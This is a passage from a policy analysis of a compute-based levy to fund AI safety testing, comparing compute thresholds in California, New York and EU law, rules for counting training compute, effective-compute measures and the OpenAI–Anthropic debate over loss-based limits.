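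The developer rule, however, depends only on the largest model. If the company improves its methods and trains that model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it owes nothing under either rule. The fund loses $30 million under the per-model levy and $58 million under the developer rule. A company near the threshold therefore has more to gain from staying below it under the developer rule.

SB 53 combines the two approaches. It classifies companies by their largest model, but most of its requirements apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic could be a large frontier developer because of Fable and still have few duties for the Claude models below the threshold. California's legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' objections,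 according to the committee's analysis. A levy with the same structure would collect money from Anthropic without giving evaluators access to most of its models.

A young company with a model above 10^26 FLOP but little revenue would owe the example levy but not New York's assessment, which applies only to large developers. A company whose models all fall below the compute threshold escapes both a per-model levy and a developer rule, whatever its revenue. At least three kinds of company are in this position.

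Some of these models come from efficient developers that train from scratch. Magic, a small American company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open base model (one that has not been post-trained), with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $500,000. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, produced a base model that predicted text better than every open one. Magic estimates that a model this good would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's methods.

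Magic says its first run used about half as much compute as GPT-3, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the larger run used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A run sixty times larger than that would still be below 10^26 FLOP. Predicting text well does not make a model good at breaking into computers, and Magic would still have to use RL to turn its base model into a capable agent. But the company says it intends to build superhuman coding agents and automate AI research, goals that would interest an evaluator.

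The same figures imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro's own pretraining took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Post-training would need to add about a quarter to bring the total to 10^25. Low compute doesn't make DeepSeek's models safe. The Carnegie Endowment cites tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, which found DeepSeek's 2025 models far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American ones. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards.)

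Other companies start from a model that somebody else trained. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a Moonshot model with about 32 billion active parameters, which was trained on 30 trillion tokens using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was 15% of the total, as Cursor's figures suggest, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It would fall below the American threshold even if a regulator counted both companies' compute.

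The last kind of company trains several moderate-sized models, like the company in the first section with seven models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each. It could spend far more on training than Magic or Cursor and still owe no levy.

The table gives each model's estimated compute and the levy that would be due on it with and without a threshold. The figures for DeepSeek and Magic, and Nesov's guesses for Opus 4, cover only pretraining.

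| Model | Estimated compute, in FLOP | Example levy | Without a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10^26 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Opus 4 models, each (Nesov's revised guess) | 7 × 10^25 | $0 | $7 million |
| Composer 2.5 | 4 × 10^25 | $0 | $4 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | 8 × 10^24 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Magic's larger run | 1.6 × 10^24 | $0 | $160,000 |

Removing the threshold would raise little revenue from Magic or DeepSeek. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to report every year on whether the law's definitions still fit, which will give the state a regular chance to reconsider its own threshold.

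## Counting cumulative training compute

A levy can capture some of the compute it would otherwise miss by counting every stage of training. Cumulative compute is the total used across all the stages that contributed to a model, so it depends on what the rule treats as a contribution. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already count more than pretraining, but they differ on what else to include.

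### What existing laws count

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for a frontier model's original training run, any later fine-tuning and RL, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's law uses the same definition. Under either law, a developer can't get below 10^26 operations by moving compute from pretraining to RL. The California text doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or discarded rollouts.

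SB 53 may have a gap when two companies train a model one after the other. A company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a model to meet the threshold. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of RL. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and seems to be a frontier model, but it may have no frontier developer because neither company met the threshold alone. The example levy applies to models, so $12 million would be due on this one, and the law would have to specify which company owes it.

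The European Union's AI Act goes further by applying its threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, and an explanatory recital lists synthetic data generation alongside pretraining and fine-tuning. In guidelines published on 18 July 2025, the European Commission (2025) said developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They should also count every operation equally whatever its number format, so a developer couldn't halve its total by converting 8-bit operations into 16-bit equivalents. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

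The Commission doesn't appear to have revised the guidelines since, but it made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably a slip for 2025.

### Wide and narrow rules

A wide rule would count all the compute used to develop a model, including experiments, the generation of training data and the training of any other model that helped to make it. The main argument for a wide rule is that developers could move their compute into any category it excluded. A narrow rule would count only the operations that directly shape the finished model.

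Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a fairly narrow counting rule in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They built on the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, and broadly agree with it on technical questions. They want totals that are comparable between companies and don't require developers to track every minor computation. They also worry that a wide rule would discourage useful research that needs a lot of compute.

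| Compute used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude |
| Rollouts used in training | Include | Include |
| Discarded rollouts | Probably include | Probably exclude |
| Private synthetic data | Include, with discarded samples | Exclude if reusable |
| Published synthetic data | Exclude | Exclude |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Exclude | Usually exclude |
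| Models merged into the final one | Include | Include, with any shared base once |

Excluding experiments can leave out most of a developer's compute, since final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at the three companies Epoch AI examined. Erben and colleagues see experiments as contributing to the whole field, much as published research does. Suppose a developer uses 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on experiments and then trains its model with 9 × 10^25. The levy is $20 million under a wide rule, which counts the experiments, and zero under a narrow one. But the same experiments usually inform several models, so a wide rule needs a way to divide their compute among those models. It would also charge a company that tried many ideas more than a rival that copied the best one.

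The case for counting rollouts is clearer, because the model being trained generates them. For some methods, generation accounts for nearly all the compute. AlphaGo Zero's search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games, while training on that move used about 10^11 FLOP.

The two sets of rules seem to differ on discarded rollouts. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. The same reasoning applies to rollouts. Erben and colleagues would let a developer leave out any output that is never used in a parameter update. The 200-billion-parameter model from the section on RL, whose developer discards half of its rollout tokens, took 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP by the Commission's method, for a levy of $10.5 million. By Erben and colleagues'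 method it took exactly 10^26 FLOP, the lowest total subject to the levy.

Synthetic data is harder to classify. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate synthetic data for Phi-4, and Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, estimates that this took about 25% as much compute as Phi-4's pretraining. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exempt all reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute. They argue that a synthetic dataset, like a human-written one, keeps its value after the training run, and that a company shouldn't pay more for generating data than for buying it. The compute used per example also varies widely, depending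 on whether the developer kept the best of ten attempts or the best of a hundred.

This exemption could cost the fund a lot. In the earlier example, where a model writes 25 tokens of training data for each one its developer keeps, generation takes 10^26 FLOP. The Commission's rule would add $10 million to the successor's levy, while the narrower rule would add nothing. Even under the Commission's rule, the developer could probably avoid the $10 million by publishing the data, though its rivals could then use it.

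### Merged, updated and modified models

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, makes four specialised versions with another 10^25 each, and merges them. Adding up the four versions' totals gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a levy of $32 million, but this charges for the base model four times. Erben and colleagues would count the base model once, which gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and a levy of $11 million.

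For a model that starts with the parameters of several existing models, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest one. Ten models at 10^25 FLOP each, combined in this way, would count as 10^25 FLOP and incur no levy. Adding their compute together would give 10^26 FLOP and a levy of $10 million. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but they saw no evidence that anyone was doing so. The Commission's guidelines appear to require adding the compute of all the models.

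Developers also release updated versions of the same model. A developer might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then make three successive releases, each adding 2 × 10^25 FLOP of RL. The cumulative totals are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the levy treats each release as a new model, the developer pays $36 million and pays for the base three times. The Commission considers everything a provider does after the large pretraining run to be part of the same model's life. On that principle, the developer would pay $14 million in total.

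In the Commission's view, a different company that modifies the model becomes the provider responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. Cursor's later training of Composer 2.5 easily exceeds this cutoff, and it raised the model's total compute from below the European threshold to above it. A company that repeated R1's post-training on DeepSeek-V3 would add only about 5%, so it would get a model that is much better at reasoning without becoming its provider.

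Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower cut-off for American rules, under which fine-tuning would count only once it passed 15% of the original training compute. They based this on a published scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. The error has to fall by about 2% before researchers can be confident that the model has improved, and the law implies that this takes:

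0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute

The smallest increase in compute with a detectable effect is calculated to be 14.4%, rounded up to a cut-off of 15%. The calculation assumes that later training improves a model at the same rate as pretraining. R1 is a strong counterexample, since the compute for its later training would fall well below the cut-off.

Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. Some of these operations are tiny. The Allen Institute for AI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train its Tülu 405B model to prefer answers that another AI model had rated as more useful, and the levy on that stage would be $50. But near a threshold, leaving out minor operations could determine whether a developer owes anything. A developer that left out just under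 a fifth of a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP total would report about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and owe nothing, instead of $12 million.

### How much of a teacher to count

Teacher models cause the largest differences between counting rules. Consider a student that its developer trained with 10^24 FLOP, partly on 10^10 tokens that a teacher wrote. The teacher has 10^12 active parameters, and its own training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Generating the tokens took:

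2 × 10^12 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

This adds 2% to the student's total. Counting the teacher's training as well raises the total about 300-fold, to 3.01 × 10^26 FLOP. The student's developer would then owe $30.1 million on a training run that cost about $1.4 million in chip time.

The teacher's developer has already paid $30 million on the same compute. If ten companies each trained a student like this one, the fund would collect about $331 million from the eleven models. All the training and data generation would take only about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which would raise $31 million if it were charged once.

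Epoch AI argues for counting the teacher's training compute because that training largely determines what the student can learn. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. In the levy example, however, the teacher's text may be only a small part of what the student learned from. If the student has 20 billion parameters, training it on those 10^10 tokens took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the student's total training compute.

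A rule could count a fair share of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, but Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can work out that share. No reliable method exists for converting a teacher's training compute into an improvement in its student. Developers also often use several teachers. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model-written answers, drew on 17 models, and the compute used to train many of them is secret.

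A levy could in principle assign the student a share of the teacher's training compute based on how many of the teacher's tokens it uses. If the teacher generates 10^15 tokens over its lifetime and the student uses 10^10 of them, the student's share is a hundred-thousandth of that compute, or 3 × 10^21 FLOP, on which the levy is $300. But nobody knows the teacher's lifetime output when the student's levy is due, and the teacher's developer would need a $300 refund to prevent double charging.

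Other rules avoid the double charge more simply. The table shows what the student's developer would owe under each, depending on whether the teacher's developer has paid.

| Rule for the student | Levy if the teacher's developer has paid | Levy if nobody has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the student's training | $0 | $0 |
| Add the generation of its data | $0 | $0 |
| Add the teacher's training too | $30.1 million | $30.1 million |
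| Use the teacher for the threshold test only | $102,000 | $102,000 |
| Add the teacher's training, with credit for any levy paid on it | $102,000 | $30.1 million |

Adding only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers is close to the Commission's approach. It leaves out the teacher's training, and this student remains uncovered. The addition can matter more when the student matches the teacher's full set of probabilities, as did the earlier student that trained on 8.3 trillion tokens. Running the teacher on all of those tokens took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which raises the total from 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. This is still too low for the example levy but is above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would include the teacher's operations in this case, but would probably exclude them when the student trains on written answers, because other models could reuse the text.

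Counting the teacher's training compute only toward the threshold follows Pistillo and Villalobos's rule for models distilled from large teachers, except that the levy also covers the compute used to generate the data.

The credit works like value-added tax, where a business deducts the tax its suppliers have paid. It raises money from a teacher that a company trained in secret or outside the levy's reach. But a small company that downloaded a foreign teacher would owe $30.1 million for a $1.4 million training run, and would probably choose another teacher or train its model elsewhere. Counting the teacher's compute only for the threshold test seems the better rule, as long as the regulator can identify the teacher.

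European guidance is less clear when the teacher and student belong to the same company. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets it as attributing the original model's compute to a distilled version. This fits the Commission's broad view that a model remains a single model as its provider keeps developing it. But an annex to the guidelines excludes the training of parent models used in distillation, even when the parent and the student are the same model. For a levy, treating an in-house student as a version of its teacher would work well, since the company would pay once and evaluators could test both.

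### Does a FLOP of RL equal a FLOP of pretraining?

Epoch AI objects that a simple sum treats all compute as equally useful. OpenAI probably turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10% of the compute it had used to pretrain GPT-4o. Yet the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, and on MATH level 5 from 50% to 95%. Longer answers account for part of the gain, but Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

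A levy could give RL a greater weight:

counted compute = pretraining compute + w × RL compute

Epoch AI estimated that o1's improvement on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to a ninefold increase in pretraining compute, which gives a rough value for w, the weight on RL compute. If RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, then 1 + 0.1w = 9, so w is 80. For two Claude models, Epoch AI found gains equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 1 to 100, depending on the test. Assuming the same RL share, w could be anywhere from 0 to 990.

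A fixed weight also works badly when a developer does a lot of RL. Composer 2.5 had about 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training from Moonshot and 3.4 × 10^25 from Cursor. With a weight of 80 on all of Cursor's training, the total would be 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP and the levy about $270 million. Without weights, the model is below the threshold. Some of Cursor's training was further pretraining on code, and the company would have a strong incentive to classify as much as possible as pretraining. The weight would also have to fall during a run, because the gains from RL level off, as Khatri and colleagues found.

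Epoch AI expects the value of reasoning training to depend on the quality of the base model and the reward model. It concludes that researchers don't yet understand these interactions well enough to build a robust measure. A legislature that set weights now would therefore have little evidence to base them on.

This objection is much more serious for the threshold than for the levy base. A threshold has to identify models that need testing, so it fails if a little RL makes a model far more capable without pushing it over the line. The base only has to divide the cost among companies predictably, and an unweighted total can do that. Epoch AI doesn't recommend abandoning compute as a measure, since the most capable models will probably still be among those trained with the most compute.

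### What auditors can check

Developers can estimate their compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method is:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, typically 20% to 60%. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the 4 × 10^14 assumed in earlier examples is a utilisation of about 40%. The other method calculates the operations in each stage from the number of active parameters and tokens, then adds them up.

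Auditors can compare the two results, but they shouldn't expect an exact match. Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by an average factor of about 1.4 across 23 estimates. They suggest averaging the two figures, but their main text recommends the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the other gives 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^25. The developer would owe just over $10 million under the geometric mean and nothing under the harmonic mean.

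The Commission lets developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^25 and stay within the margin. This tolerance makes sense for a rule that only triggers extra duties and that the Commission can override by designating a model below the threshold. It is too generous for a levy, since it could let a developer avoid a $12 million bill. A levy would need a narrower margin or a gradual charge that starts at zero at the threshold.

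To make checks possible, Erben and colleagues propose that developers record the chips used in each stage, how long they ran, their utilisation, the model's architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate. Hardware records show how much computing was done, but not always what it was for. If a chip runs several processes at once, its logs can't separate them. A rule that excludes particular techniques therefore depends on the developer's own classification or requires separate chips for the excluded work, which is a practical argument for a rule with fewer exclusions. Rollout generation should be one of the easier stages to measure, because developers often already run it on separate chips.

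A dishonest developer could make both estimates agree, so auditors also need outside evidence. Cloud companies' billing records can show the maximum compute a customer could have used, but they are less useful if the developer owns its data centres or splits a run among several cloud companies. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would often need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. An honest company with very efficient methods could also produce such a model, so unusually good performance can justify an audit but isn't enough to justify a levy bill. Chips that log their own activity could provide stronger evidence, but Erben and colleagues wrote that the necessary technology wasn't available yet.

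Regulators also need the legal right to see the records. In Europe, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and include its compute estimate and method. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 does not list training compute among the items for developers' transparency reports. The state's yearly review of the law's definitions has to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, and whether a developer can tell before training begins that it will be covered. Both would be harder with a count that includes teacher models and discarded data than with a simple sum of the training stages.

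### Models that stay below the threshold

A full count would put few of the models in the previous section over the threshold. McCandlish's figure for Anthropic's Claude models already included post-training, though adding data generation might bring a few of them over. A model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP needs another quarter to reach the threshold, about the proportion that synthetic data added to Phi-4's pretraining compute. A model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, such as Composer 2.5, would need to have used another one and a half times that amount on items the estimate left out.

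Even if DeepSeek used as much compute for V4 Pro's RL as for its pretraining, as xAI did with Grok 4, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would still owe nothing under the example levy. Magic attributes its low total to more efficient pretraining, and a count of operations can't correct for differences in efficiency.

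## Counting effective compute

Effective compute is meant to correct for differences in efficiency. It multiplies the compute that a developer physically used by a factor for how much better its methods are than those of a baseline year:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency factor

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, which is 1 in the baseline year. If new methods need only a third as much compute to reach the same performance, the factor is 3, and a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10^26. A rule still has to specify which stages and teacher models count toward the physical total before the factor is applied.

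The factor can describe the whole industry or a single model. An industry factor depends only on the date, so all developers who train models in the same year multiply by the same number. A model's own factor depends on how good its developer's methods are, and somebody has to measure it for each model.

### Estimating the factor

One way to estimate the factor uses pretraining loss, which is lower for models that predict text better. (Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss itself.) As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, loss falls predictably as developers increase compute, following a power law:

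loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to models from the baseline year. They then measure a new model's loss and use the curve to find how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach it. They divide that amount by the new model's physical compute to get the factor.

Suppose b is 0.05, close to the value in an influential 2020 study by OpenAI researchers. Ten times as much compute then lowers the loss by 11%. If a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP and gets a loss 11% lower than the old methods would have given, the factor is 10. The run counts as 4 × 10^26 FLOP and the levy is $40 million. But the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used has an exponent of 0.15. With that exponent, the same 11% corresponds to only 2.15 times as much compute, so the run counts as 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer owes nothing.

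Test scores give a second estimate, the compute-equivalent gain, which Epoch AI calculated for early reasoning models. Unlike loss, it includes the effects of RL and longer answers, but it varies widely between tests, from 1 to 100 for one pair of Claude models. For a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 1 would mean no levy, while a gain of 100 would mean a levy of $200 million.

A broad index such as Epoch AI's reduces dependence on any single test. Epoch AI defines the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To turn points into a compute factor, a researcher needs to know how many points the old methods would have gained from extra compute.

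Meta's Llama 2 models allow a crude version of the calculation. Meta trained versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the larger one took ten times as much compute, about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. In Epoch AI's data, the small model scores 94 and the large one 114, a difference of about 19 points. Microsoft released Phi-4 17 months later, having trained it with about as much compute as the larger Llama model. Phi-4 scores 131, which is 17 points higher than that model. If ten times the compute adds 19 points, Phi-4's methods had the same effect as using about eight times the compute.

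That estimate could easily be wrong. Epoch AI's confidence range for the small Llama model is 68 to 103. If ten times the compute added only 10 points, the factor would be about 50. Phi-4 also learned from synthetic data that GPT-4o had written, so part of its apparent efficiency comes from GPT-4o's compute.

### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard historical estimate. They fitted scaling laws in which a given amount of compute goes further each year, using more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from models dating from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore multiplied by about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over the same period, growth in compute improved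 models more than better algorithms did.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used the index method instead. Its estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the improvement of about 22,000 times that the 2024 estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could account for less than a factor of 10. Adding other innovations from published research still left the total below 100. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Allowing for this, they could explain a gain of about 7,000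 times for the largest models.

An industry-wide efficiency factor based on the largest models would therefore overstate how much more efficient small models have become. A levy that used this factor would charge developers of small models for much larger gains than they had made.

Progress may have sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, analyses losses that OpenAI published in November for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so this isn't a measurement of efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI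 measured the loss. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, believes better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI ability, according to 机器之心. Ho and colleagues found the opposite for the years up to 2023. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

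### What companies did with the measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both used effective compute to decide when to test their own models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and planned to track it with measures such as loss on a test set. The company promised to check for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It wanted the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that training could continue safely during testing.

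The factor of six proved hard to establish. Anthropic (2026) says that in its first year under the policy, the tests in one area had not been designed to show such a margin, and its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but applied it to performance on automated tests in risky areas. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of data about subjects such as coding and science, but it called the method an open research question and warned that it might replace the measure. It had no usable metric for fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, so it required a new assessment after six months of such improvements.

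Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version relies on developers making a strong case that their systems are safe. One of its thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which a footnote illustrates with effective compute. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold in a year.

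OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set a shorter interval, calling for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three categories of dangerous capability. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under the EU's AI Act, uses legal compute thresholds but says that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

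These companies knew their own training methods and compute totals, and Anthropic still couldn't measure the effect of post-training. A regulator would know less and need more precision, because a twofold error in effective compute would double or halve a levy, while the same error leads a company to test a model somewhat early or late.

### The example levy after two years

If efficiency triples every year, slightly faster than Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the industry factor is 9 after two years. A run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP then counts as 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer pays $36 million instead of nothing.

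The same models become liable if the regulator leaves compute alone and divides the threshold by nine:

4 × 10^25 × 9 ≥ 10^26 is the same test as 4 × 10^25 ≥ 10^26 / 9

The new threshold is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A statistics office or research institute could publish an efficiency index every year, and the threshold would fall as measured efficiency improves. If the price per physical FLOP stays the same, the developer owes $4 million. The table applies both rules to the estimates from the section on capable models, assuming a baseline two years before those models.

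| Model | Fixed threshold | Effective compute | Indexed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | $30 million | $270 million | $30 million |
| Opus 4 models, each (Nesov's revised guess) | $0 | $63 million | $7 million |
| Composer 2.5 | $0 | $36 million | $4 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Magic's larger run | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Charging for effective compute triples the levy on a physical FLOP every year. The example levy starts at about 7% of the rental cost of a training run, and would reach 64% after two years and nearly twice the rental cost after three. Evaluations are getting more expensive, but it's hard to see why a fund would need increases on that scale. Lawmakers could compensate by cutting the rate by a factor of nine, which would produce exactly the bills in the last column. An indexed threshold produces the same bills without a rate cut.

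An indexed threshold also handles uncertainty about the rate of progress better than the effective-compute levy does. Over two years, Ho and colleagues' range implies progress by a factor of between 3.3 and 28. At either end of that range, the developer of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP run owes $4 million with an indexed threshold, but under the effective-compute levy it could owe between $13 million and $112 million. The uncertainty does affect which smaller runs are liable. DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, would be liable at the fast end of the range and exempt at the slow end.

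According to Ansari, Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act already allows the threshold to be updated but gives no automatic formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability has to fall as methods improve.

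A levy that funds tests for dangerous abilities fits the second purpose better, but the threshold can't keep falling forever. With a threefold gain each year, the threshold would fall to 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years, or about $580,000 of chip time at the rental prices used earlier. Universities and small companies could then owe a levy, though only about $41,000 at the threshold.

There is also a case for stopping the index once society has adapted. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model to move to a less strict safety level if defences against the danger improved. A legislature could similarly pause the index if, say, better software security made a certain level of hacking ability less useful to attackers.

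### Pachocki's limits and Kaplan's reply

Two of the companies a levy would target have recently debated whether loss can serve as a common yardstick. They wanted a way to slow the development of the most advanced AI until safety research catches up, and were not discussing levies.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that developers should use perplexity and other measurements to set common safety limits, which they would not cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's latest internal model was at 0.732. At the pace METR measured for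 2026, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Loss is attractive for this purpose because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and keeps improving after models reach the top scores on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before RL begins, so a levy's administrators could identify an unusually capable base model early.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most serious for a levy is that loss leaves out RL, as the OpenAI models in his comparison show. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, and 机器之心 reported the figures.

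| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A levy would also penalize GPT-4.5 more if both models were above the threshold. On a baseline curve with an exponent of 0.05, its lower loss corresponds to about 1.8 times as much effective compute as o3's, so its developer would owe 80% more for it than for o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to RL. Anthropic's models also show capability rising without a lower loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

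Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, by changing how quickly parameter updates shrink at the end of training or by adding training goals other than predicting the next token. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a worse figure wouldn't hurt sales. By contrast, a developer could lower a capability score only by selling a worse product or lying about it.

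Doing this would save a lot of money under a levy. On the same curve, a 1% increase in measured loss reduces effective compute by about 18%. For the model with the $36 million levy, that would save $6.5 million.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extreme way to cheat a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, so any test text containing a Z would give it infinite perplexity. They think auditors would catch such an obvious trick and could look for subtler ones by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure that anyone could always tell cheating from a legitimate change in training methods. They still support the proposal because developers could improve a flawed standard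 over time.

Comparing losses across companies also takes care, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 1,800 tokens with an average loss of 0.6. The second model has a lower loss per token but a higher total loss, at 1,080 versus 1,040. A regulator could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same hidden text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared dataset fairly easily.

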